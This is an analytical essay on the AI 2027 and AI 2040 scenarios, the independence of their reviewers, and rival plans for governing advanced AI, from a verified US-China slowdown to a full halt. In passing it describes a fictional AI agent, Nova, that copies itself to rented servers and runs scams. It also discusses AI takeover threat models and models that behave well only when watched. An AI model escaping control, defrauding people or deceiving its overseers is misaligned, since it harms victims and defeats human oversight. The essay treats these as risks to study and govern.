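When *AI 2027* came out, its team published short biographies of its members. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Lifland had done research on making AI more robust and co-founded AI Digest. Larsen had done safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard and had been a fellow at an AI policy institute. Alexander, the blogger, had rewritten the text to make it more engaging. None of the biographies mentions work in diplomacy or on Chinese politics.

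The AI Futures Project sought outside advice. More than 100 people commented on *AI 2027*, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work, and the project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to it. For *AI 2040*, the project also spoke to policymakers and national security experts, and it paid Ngo to criticise the plan while the team was writing it.

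Such advice helps less when the reviewers make similar mistakes, because more reviewers then add little. If *n* reviewers have equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average opinion is as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. For 100 reviewers and a correlation of 0.2, this is about five.

The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* may also reflect its authors' outlook. Participants take roles such as the American president or China's leader and decide what to do as events unfold. This is a good way to discover moves that a single writer would miss. But if the person playing Xi learned about the Chinese leadership from the same sources as the authors, the exercise mostly shows what the authors' acquaintances think Xi would do.

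Reviewers may also check the reasoning without questioning the premises. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of *AI 2040*, called himself agnostic about the difficulty of aligning AI and the economics of advanced AI. He granted the scenario's assumptions, including that the world governs itself well under Plan A, and was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in its conclusions. This is good evidence that the scenario is consistent, but most of the criticism is about the assumptions he granted.

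Some of the people who praised the plan have close links to its authors. Buck Shlegeris, who called it the best summary of the possible plans, runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment Plan A would need. He discloses both this and his contribution to the text.

Friends and colleagues can disagree, though. Nate Soares, who runs Larsen's former employer, MIRI, praised the scenario as the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that Plan A would work as written. He thinks its main value might be to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, a full halt.

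### The study of an "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of this wider circle in 2024. They called it the "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The study is qualitative and asks how the community's social, intellectual and organisational habits sustain it. It looks at four places where this happens:

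- web forums and career advice, which bring people in
- AI forecasting
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues found that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe a typical path in which a student joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends free time reading AI safety papers from the forums. The student's friends, career and ideas about the future then all come from much the same community. Funding helped the community grow quickly, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of its organisations. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community continued to grow. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so Ahmed and colleagues expect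 it to keep influencing how the world discusses AI.

The study came out a year before *AI 2027*, so it can't show that the community's habits shaped that scenario. It also describes one community in depth and leaves out comparable ones, such as the researchers who focus on AI's present harms, who also have funders, conferences and shared assumptions. Without a comparison, it's hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed or just newer than most fields.

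When somebody shared the paper on one of the community's forums, a reader complained about its long blocks of text and couldn't find the main point in its introduction. The comment didn't answer the paper's argument.

A later article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who live together, date each other and have close friends at the companies whose products they study. Much of their funding comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The largest donor that Transformer discusses, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so this criticism comes partly from inside the network.

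METR, whose estimate suggests that events are now ahead of *AI 2027*, belongs to the same network. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from funding and recruiting organisations linked to effective altruism. A confirmation from METR is therefore less independent than one from researchers without such ties, though the ties don't make its measurements wrong.

Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on AI scheming with experiments from about 50 years ago in which scientists tried to teach apes language. The paper warns that a small group of overlapping authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into odd behaviour. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, safety researchers outside universities gave several reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I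 want to talk to are already working with me."

Scenario writers have a reasonable defence for publishing outside journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Many academic reviewers are overworked, and some now delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. *AI 2027* would have gained little from a journal that published its forecasts for 2025 in 2026. But a journal might have sent the chapter on China to a China specialist who had never heard of the scenario's writers.

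### Disagreement inside the community

The AI safety community is less united than its critics sometimes suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered when AI would reach human level, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the community had made.

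Seven of the 17 respondents at least partly accepted the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer didn't raise every subject with everybody, so the other eight may have held either view, and the share who accepted the story could be anywhere from 41 to 88 percent. Four respondents thought AI progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Some worried more about extreme inequality or collapsing institutions than about an AI seizing power.

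They also disagreed about politics. Krueger said the fundamental issue is that people are really bad at solving global coordination problems. He pointed to climate change, where scientists have agreed for 40 or 50 years and governments still aren't taking effective action together. An expert who thinks this way would find Plan A's quick deal at least as doubtful as Friedman does. So someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity without being optimistic about treaties.

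Several respondents made the same complaints as outside critics. Among the most common were that the community relied too much on theory, was too insular, lacked independent thought and supported the leading AI companies in ways that encouraged a race. Some thought the community had ignored policy for too long, and others thought its calls for a pause were unhelpful.

These interviews are better evidence that disagreement exists than of how common each opinion is. The interviewer chose people partly for their diverse views, and all of them took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample lacks some of the most pessimistic people in the field. The most recent interview is nearly three years old, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

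### Do Europeans write different politics?

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its own AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, using a much more formal method than the AI Futures Project did. The team began with 25 factors that could affect the future of AI and narrowed them to nine that seemed important and reasonably independent. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the United States leads China by less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement.

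The team treated each of the nine factors as either true or false, which gives 512 possible worlds. It threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people employed directly by AI companies and chose not to say how likely each scenario was.

This method makes writers consider worlds they would skip if they wrote a single story. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits and talk of an arms race fades by 2027. But people still had to decide which of the 512 worlds to keep. They dismissed an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, because they thought AI would become a national security priority only if it greatly accelerated research. That is a political assumption, and the long rivalry over chips shows that governments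 can treat AI as a security matter well before it accelerates research that much.

CFG isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its experts, as was Tom Davidson, who later criticised Plan A. CFG's team also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027*.

The closest match to Plan A is the "Diplomacy" scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams to make the fast profits a user asked it for. It has collected about $140,000 by the time its maker and the American military shut it down. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. Sceptics concede that something may have changed, and policymakers start listening to safety research they had ignored.

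| | *AI 2040* | CFG's "Diplomacy" |
|---|---|---|
| What moves leaders | Several incidents, then an election dominated by AI | One rogue AI |
| First deal between the United States and China | 2029, with a halt to training and mutual inspections | 2029, with limits on releasing models but not on developing them |
| Wider agreement | Most countries join within about a year | In one ending, dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031 |
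| Europe's role | Small | Provides computing power and research, and helps to shape the rules |

CFG expects less from the first deal. In its scenario, the American president's advisory council is split between people who fear AI and people who fear China. The two leaders refuse to stop research at home, and both governments know military projects will continue in secret. The full treaty comes about four years after the incident, and only once researchers have found a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems. In the other ending, trust breaks down and safety becomes another source of rivalry between the great powers.

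The scenario seems to reflect where its authors are based, and it gives officials in Brussels a larger role than *AI 2040* does. Britain helps to run the first security summit, London gets a global research institute, and the European Commission pledges 35 percent of the capacity of its new AI data centres to safety and security research.

CFG, a different institution with a more formal method, produced a slower and weaker deal, but that deal depends at least as much on an incident that proves the safety researchers right. In its scenario, a theft of $140,000 changes world politics within weeks, whereas the real incidents of 2026 led to a reporting rule in one country. Both scenarios may need such an incident because the two groups share experts and sources, or because any writer would find it hard to imagine an international agreement on AI without one.

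### Critics have stakes too

None of this shows that the scenarios are wrong. A claim about how many chips China could hide is true or false regardless of who makes it, and readers who can check the calculation don't need to know the author's background. Background matters more when the authors offer a judgement with little argument, because readers then have to decide how far to trust them. The claim that Beijing will come to see AI as the authors do is mostly such a judgement.

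People also join the AI safety community because they already believe that AI is dangerous, so another member's agreement is only weak evidence that it is. Agreement would be stronger evidence if sceptics kept changing their minds after looking closely, or if members often left because the arguments no longer convinced them.

Hotz says he was once persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments and gave them up after he began making physical products. He now dismisses the authors as part of a "cult of intelligence". But he has a business interest in the dispute, because one of his companies, tiny corp, sells computers for running AI locally, and Plan A would restrict who can own powerful chips and stop the release of more advanced models that anyone can run. He also holds strong libertarian views. He wants AI that never refuses its owner's requests, even to help cover up a murder, and he compares Plan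 A's control of chips to Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of privately held gold.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that making a chip takes about three months and barely involves people, so smarter software would do little to speed it up. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could transform manufacturing overnight, but a weaker objection to a takeoff driven by better algorithms on existing chips, which is how the takeoff in *AI 2027* begins.

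Larger commercial interests are also involved. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Venture capitalists and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Technology companies have also used rivalry with China to argue against regulation. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer recalls Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of user data. Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

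1a3orn's objections partly reflect personal values too. At the start of the essay, 1a3orn says that some are about whether Plan A would work and others are about things 1a3orn cares about, such as keeping governments from reading what people ask their AIs. A reader who cares less about privacy can set the second kind aside and still ask why the Chinese government would sign.

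## If such a deal is unlikely, why write it down, and do the alternatives assume less?

Even the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks it is unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo argues that people should recommend what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. The project presented the scenario as "the least bad plan we currently know of", so a critic who finds Plan A unrealistic still has to show that some other plan assumes less.

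### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote a story partly because it thinks most AI policies fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how a writer takes a proposal and sets out a plausible series of events in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own best interests. The proposal has a problem if nobody can write such a story, but having one is only a first test and isn't enough to justify adopting the proposal.

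One example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using a system it distrusts while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. The law might still prevent some reckless releases earlier. Another example is beating China to superintelligence. People who want to win the race seldom say what the winner would do with its lead. The writer Gwern asked whether a winner with a one-year lead would hack the Chinese programme, bomb it, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

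The method also changed the team's plan. They wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

But scenario scrutiny can't test what a writer has decided to assume. When a reader objected that Donald Trump often acts against any obvious national interest, the AI Futures Project replied that it counts against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor acts against its incentives. Such a plan can still be defended if someone explains why the actor would do so. Plan A falls short of that standard because the scenario doesn't explain America's good choices.

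Another reader said that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule whom and who complies without enforcement. Checking for these is a useful addition to the method, because a writer required to name the official with legal authority over each step of Plan A would have considered Congress and the courts much sooner.

### Why details persuade

Detailed stories can also make unlikely events seem likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Half of the analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. The geometric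 mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together.

That is logically impossible. Every future with both events is also a future with a suspension, so the chance of both can't be larger than the chance of a suspension. Yet the analysts who read the longer version gave an estimate more than three times as high. An invasion provides a reason for breaking off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

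*AI 2040* has many links of this kind. Alarming incidents lead to an election about AI, the election leads to an offer to China, and unrest in China leads its government to accept. Although these links make each event seem more natural, every added event makes the whole story less likely.

The analysts in Istanbul each saw only one version, so they couldn't notice the contradiction. Readers of *AI 2040* are in a similar position. Larsen points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth, so readers have to compare a long story with a few paragraphs of principle.

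This doesn't always help the longer story. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says his first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem is just very hard and that Plan A is the best plan anyone has. The details had made him see how much could go wrong, which a vaguer plan might have hidden.

A policy can also be good even if the scenario written about it is very unlikely. Its value depends on how well it does in the many futures that differ from that scenario, and one scenario is little help in judging that. Brookings (2020) warned in a paper on scenario planning that planners are more likely to cling to a first estimate when they work from one scenario. The AI Futures Project agrees that this may be the biggest risk of its method, and says it is one reason for writing several scenarios. Larsen would like competing scenarios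 for other plans, including plans he thinks are worse than Plan A but easier to carry out.

### Wanted or only expected?

Richard Ngo has a different complaint about the format. He calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation, and says readers can't tell which parts its authors want, which they don't mind, and which they dislike but included for realism.

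His main example is the handover of power to AIs. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over in 2040. Ngo asks whether this is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one that is easy to sell. He would want a much slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change within two years. He also doubts that anybody wants "five centuries in five years", the scenario's description of the pace of change after the deal. He thinks even people who favour fast progress mostly do so because they don't expect it to be that fast.

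The ambiguity can have political effects. If the AI Futures Project left out a slower path because it thought governments would refuse one, its scenario helps make that path look unrealistic. Opponents can now say that even people who fear superintelligence want it by 2040. Ngo advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz added that a story has to choose one path, and that critics would have mocked the team for leaving out dates. He also reported that the team would prefer a slower handover.

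The supplement is a good answer for a careful reader, but that last detail supports Ngo's point. Alexander admits that the date is there mainly to keep the story moving, but it is in the title, and many people will take it for a recommendation.

### What the other plans require

*AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Larsen's list adds a joint international laboratory and limits on chips. Some critics would prefer to have no master plan.

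| Plan | Who has to agree | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The United States, China and most other countries | Officials keep making good judgements for ten years |
| B: sabotage rivals | The American government | China can't or won't respond in kind |
| C: spend the lead on safety | One cautious company, or several that share the lead | The lead is long enough, and the companies stop in time |
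| D: race | Nobody | Companies learn to control superintelligence as they build it, and the winner behaves well |
| S: halt | The United States, China and every country that could train advanced AI | The halt lasts until people know how to proceed safely |
| Chip limits | The countries that own most of the chips | Better algorithms don't make up for missing chips too quickly |
| Joint laboratory | Its members, and everyone they keep behind | Members agree on who controls the result |
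| Case by case | Whoever a particular problem concerns | Mistakes are small enough to correct |

Plan B doesn't require a deal with China, but it works as intended only if one side is far better at sabotage or the other side tolerates it. Suppose the American lead is eight months, and sabotage delays Chinese developers by a year. The lead is then 20 months, which leaves much more time for safety research. If China responds in kind and delays American companies by a year, the lead is back to eight months, and both countries reach superintelligence a year later than they otherwise would. Mutual sabotage is then a sort of slowdown without a treaty, but with a much greater risk of war.

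Plan D requires no agreement, so it is the easiest to carry out, but the hard part comes at the end. According to the AI Futures Project, even if a company solved alignment, a tiny group or one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and everyone else would have to trust them.

### Spending the lead

Plan C needs the fewest people. Under it, a company that takes the danger seriously gets ahead, then uses its lead for safety research before it builds superintelligence. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), by a co-writer of *AI 2027*, defends this plan as the backup if governments don't agree on a pause.

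Companies that agree to pause can do so until the first company that refuses would overtake them. Suppose one company leads, a second is three months behind and a third is five months behind. If only the leader is willing to stop, it can spend three months on safety before the second company catches up. If the second company is also willing, the two can pause together for five months. Alexander wants the companies to pause at the last moment, when they can study AIs on the brink of superintelligence, though he calls the plan dangerous.

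Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that a cautious company should stop now, whatever its rivals do, and that its worried employees should quit. He objects that this would give up the backup for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a global pause.

A rough calculation shows how large the increase would have to be. Lifland estimates a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race and 72 percent under Plan A. Suppose a well-spent lead would raise the chance in a race from 25 to 35 percent, and that a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening anyway. If stopping now ruins that backup, it lowers the chance of avoiding takeover by 10 points in the 90 percent of futures without a pause, or 9 points on average. Each extra percentage point in the chance of a pause adds 0.47 points, which is 1 percent of the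 gap between 25 and 72. To offset the loss, the company's decision to stop would therefore have to raise the chance of a pause by about 19 percentage points, from 10 to 29 percent. One company stopping would probably not do that, though several companies that stopped together and published their reasons might come closer.

Plan C assumes less agreement than Plan A but more self-control from the leading companies. Its weak point is the claim that they would stop when the time came. A company would have to recognise the last safe moment to stop while a rival was a few months behind and enormous profits were within reach. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee faces this choice and keeps going.

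### A complete halt

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he thinks Plan A would probably fail even if governments carried it out. He expects that people using AIs to work on alignment would tend to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that officials with a plan to keep moving would be unlikely to listen.

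Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this view in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that most AI companies dislike the idea of handing control to AIs but have no better plan. The only way he knows to avoid a handover without accepting something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Plan A delays the handover but still includes one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, shows what a halt might look like. It argues that because nobody can say when companies will build superintelligence, waiting for clear signs before adopting a treaty could mean acting too late. In three years, AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and a few more years of similar progress might take it well beyond human level.

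The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. A hidden cluster just under the chip limit would need around five years to finish one banned training run. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second at full speed and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, which comes to about 2 × 10^23 a year.

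A halt has a simpler rule than Plan A, and some of its supporters think that makes it easier to achieve. Under Plan A, regulators have to judge year after year which new systems are safe, while companies everywhere press them for permission. Under Plan S, they refuse permission until there is a very strong consensus to proceed. Supporters cite human cloning, which governments have largely prevented. The precedent is limited, because a country that gave up cloning didn't have to fear that a rival would use it to defeat them.

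The simpler rule would also affect more people. Plan A's declarations eventually cover owners of about 2,800 H100s, while MIRI's limit is 16, or 175 times lower. At the price implied by Plan A's first threshold, 16 H100s cost about $160,000, which many universities and medium-sized firms could afford. The draft treaty would also forbid some kinds of research, whereas Plan A would have companies publish theirs.

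### Would a halt last?

Lifland considers Plan S a big improvement on Plans B, C and D, but he prefers Plan A because he expects any deal to be fragile. He puts the risk that a deal collapses or becomes badly impaired at 35 to 40 percent within five years, and the project's figure for ten years is 48 percent. Together, these estimates imply that most of the risk falls in the first five years, and that a deal that survives them has only a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five.

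Some supporters of a halt want it to last 25 years or more. If the lower risk continued for every later five-year period, a deal would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting that long. Lifland guesses, without confidence, that a halt would be less stable than Plan A, because better AIs under Plan A could help people develop technology that makes the deal more likely to last.

If a deal is likely to fail, it matters how people use the time before it does. After three years of Plan A, better AIs would have helped them with alignment research and government decisions, while a three-year halt would have given them the same time but far fewer other benefits. Lifland says that if the risk of collapse were very low, he would rate the two plans about equally or perhaps prefer the halt.

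This argument omits the situation people would face after each plan failed. With all the chips that Plan A adds, a takeoff in 2033 would last about two weeks on Forethought's reading. If governments had frozen the supply of chips during a halt, a takeoff after the halt collapsed would take about a year. A failed halt would leave people with less knowledge but more time to react. Which outcome is better depends on whether AIs can help with alignment, and Lifland and Soares disagree about that.

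Secret projects are also a problem for a halt, because a hidden project with 100,000 chips might slowly overtake everyone. Under Plan A, that project would compete with legal AIs that keep improving.

Limits on chips fall between the two plans. Countries would cap the number of chips they own or buy, as nuclear powers have capped missiles, and inspectors would mostly count chips without having to check what they were used for. If the United States has ten times China's computing power and both give up half, the ratio stays at ten to one. This avoids the shift in power that makes Plan A hard for Washington to accept, but it also makes American superiority permanent, which Yishan thinks China would reject. The limits would also lose their effect as algorithms improved. If each chip could do twice as much every year, the same number of chips could do 32 times as much after five years.

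### The case against a master plan

Some critics object to the whole exercise. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technology writer Naam describes two visions of safety. In one, the most trustworthy people build a single extremely powerful AI before anyone else. In the other, billions of people have access to many AIs, and safety comes from checks and balances and systems that don't depend on any one centre. He admits that the second world would have accidents, criminals and unintended effects, as earlier technologies did. He favours it because plural societies have done most for people's freedom and well-being, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different.

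Plan A doesn't fully match either vision. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies build advanced AI, and all publish their research. But the United States and China limit what anyone may build, and Naam has reason to worry about two governments having so much control. He has said he would change his mind given evidence of a fast takeoff, together with a risk that people lose control and a plausible reason for AIs to act against them, but Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would be enough.

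1a3orn has a similar fear about monitoring. Kokotajlo answered that only Plan S could seriously claim to have less frightening surveillance, and that governments might become authoritarian under the other plans too. This is a reasonable point against Plans B and D, since a government or company that won the race would have superintelligences to use for surveillance. But the danger remains under Plan A, which gives officials access to the machines from the first year. Surveillance under Plan S might not be milder either, judging by MIRI's treaty, which sets a far lower threshold for monitoring chips.

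Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thinks people's reactions to such plans depend mainly on whether they fear the power of AIs, companies or governments. By Mowshowitz's account, Krier would rather muddle through than adopt a plan, and notes that governments have already begun doing things that pessimists said they never would. The reporting rule and the US–China incident channel of autumn 2026 fit that description and needed no grand design, but they don't restrict what anyone may build.

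Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making Claude Mythos safe. Researchers have learned a lot about safety by working with stronger models, and companies have a commercial reason to want models that do as they're told. Larsen replied that Plan A accounts for this by quickly scaling AI to the level of top human experts before pausing. Tabarrok's question is a better objection to an early halt than to Plan A.

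Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the most developed version of a gradual approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. A hospital can improve its computer security and a legislature can fix its procedures without China's agreement.

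This approach requires less agreement than any other except a race, but it assumes there will be time to notice and correct mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks that without deliberate steering, competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions to AIs, because anyone who refused would lose to someone who didn't. Institutions might adapt if this happened over 40 years, but probably not if it happened over two.

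### How powerful, and how soon?

Vitalik Buterin sees this as the whole dispute. He says he would join the critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to Kokotajlo's team if he were confident that superintelligence will arrive in 2030. Because he is unsure which is true, he favours work that is worth doing either way, such as better cryptography, secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is good but thinks it wouldn't be enough if superintelligence came.

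A simple inequality shows how far Buterin is right. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would otherwise come soon. If it would, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 47 percentage points compared with a race, according to Lifland's estimates. Let *r* be the risk, also in percentage points, that governments abuse the plan's controls so badly that the result is as bad as a takeover. Plan A is then better than a race if 47 × *p* is greater than *r*. This means *r* must be below about 2.4 points if *p* is 5 percent, or below 23.5 points if *p* is 50 percent.

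Beliefs about AI matter a great deal, as Buterin says, but two people who both put *p* at 50 percent will still disagree if one thinks *r* is 5 points and the other thinks it is 30. Krier's observation about whose power people fear explains that disagreement.

Ngo doubts that *p* is as high as Kokotajlo's team believes. In July 2026 he argued that someone who saw today's benchmark scores 10 or 20 years ago would have expected AIs with enormous political power, far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, or at least the loss of a large share of office jobs. None of these had happened, he wrote, and anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff should explain why the next decade will be different. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in 10 to 20 years control of AI will matter about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does today.

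Events that autumn contradicted the claim about breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. In November, mathematicians used AI to solve problems including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers for over 160 years. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year in his field "for now". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

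Ngo's distinction between what AI can do and what it changes has held up better. AIs have proved famous theorems without gaining political power or replacing office workers on a large scale. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' use of AI to speed up research is also a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before supports Kokotajlo. Such an effect could grow for some time before it was visible in the rest of the economy.

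Ngo's favourite explanation for the gap is that clever individuals don't automatically add up to progress. Psychology has employed many brilliant people for decades, he says, and much of their work didn't hold up when others repeated it. The mathematical results are mixed evidence for this explanation. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents at the company Axiom Math took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. So AIs can build on one another's work on a large scale. But these agents had a program that rejected every faulty step, and psychologists have nothing like it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

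AI research contains both kinds of task. A company can quickly measure whether a new training method raises a model's test scores, but it can't so easily measure whether the model shares its makers' aims, since a model that doesn't might behave well whenever anyone is looking. If Ngo is right about where AIs struggle, AIs could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research. That would be a reason to expect less of the AI-assisted alignment research that Plan A relies on, and it would strengthen Soares's case as much as Ngo's.

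People still disagree about how fast AI will change the world, so Buterin's proposal to agree on triggers in advance has some appeal. It works like a bet. Suppose a slowdown has a 20 percent chance of happening without an agreement, and that optimists think the triggers have a 5 percent chance of occurring while pessimists think 80 percent. If both sides agree to slow down only when the triggers occur, the optimists believe they have cut the chance of a needless slowdown from 20 percent to 5, and the pessimists believe they have raised the chance of a necessary one from 20 percent to 80.

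Whether the bet was useful would depend on its triggers. If the two sides had listed far-reaching scientific breakthroughs in July, they would have had to act by December, and optimists could fairly have objected that theorems do no harm. Unemployment above 25 percent, one of Buterin's suggestions, could come too late, because in a takeoff that began inside a few companies, most people might keep their jobs until it was nearly over. The speed of AI research would be a better trigger, but outsiders can measure it only if the companies first give them access.
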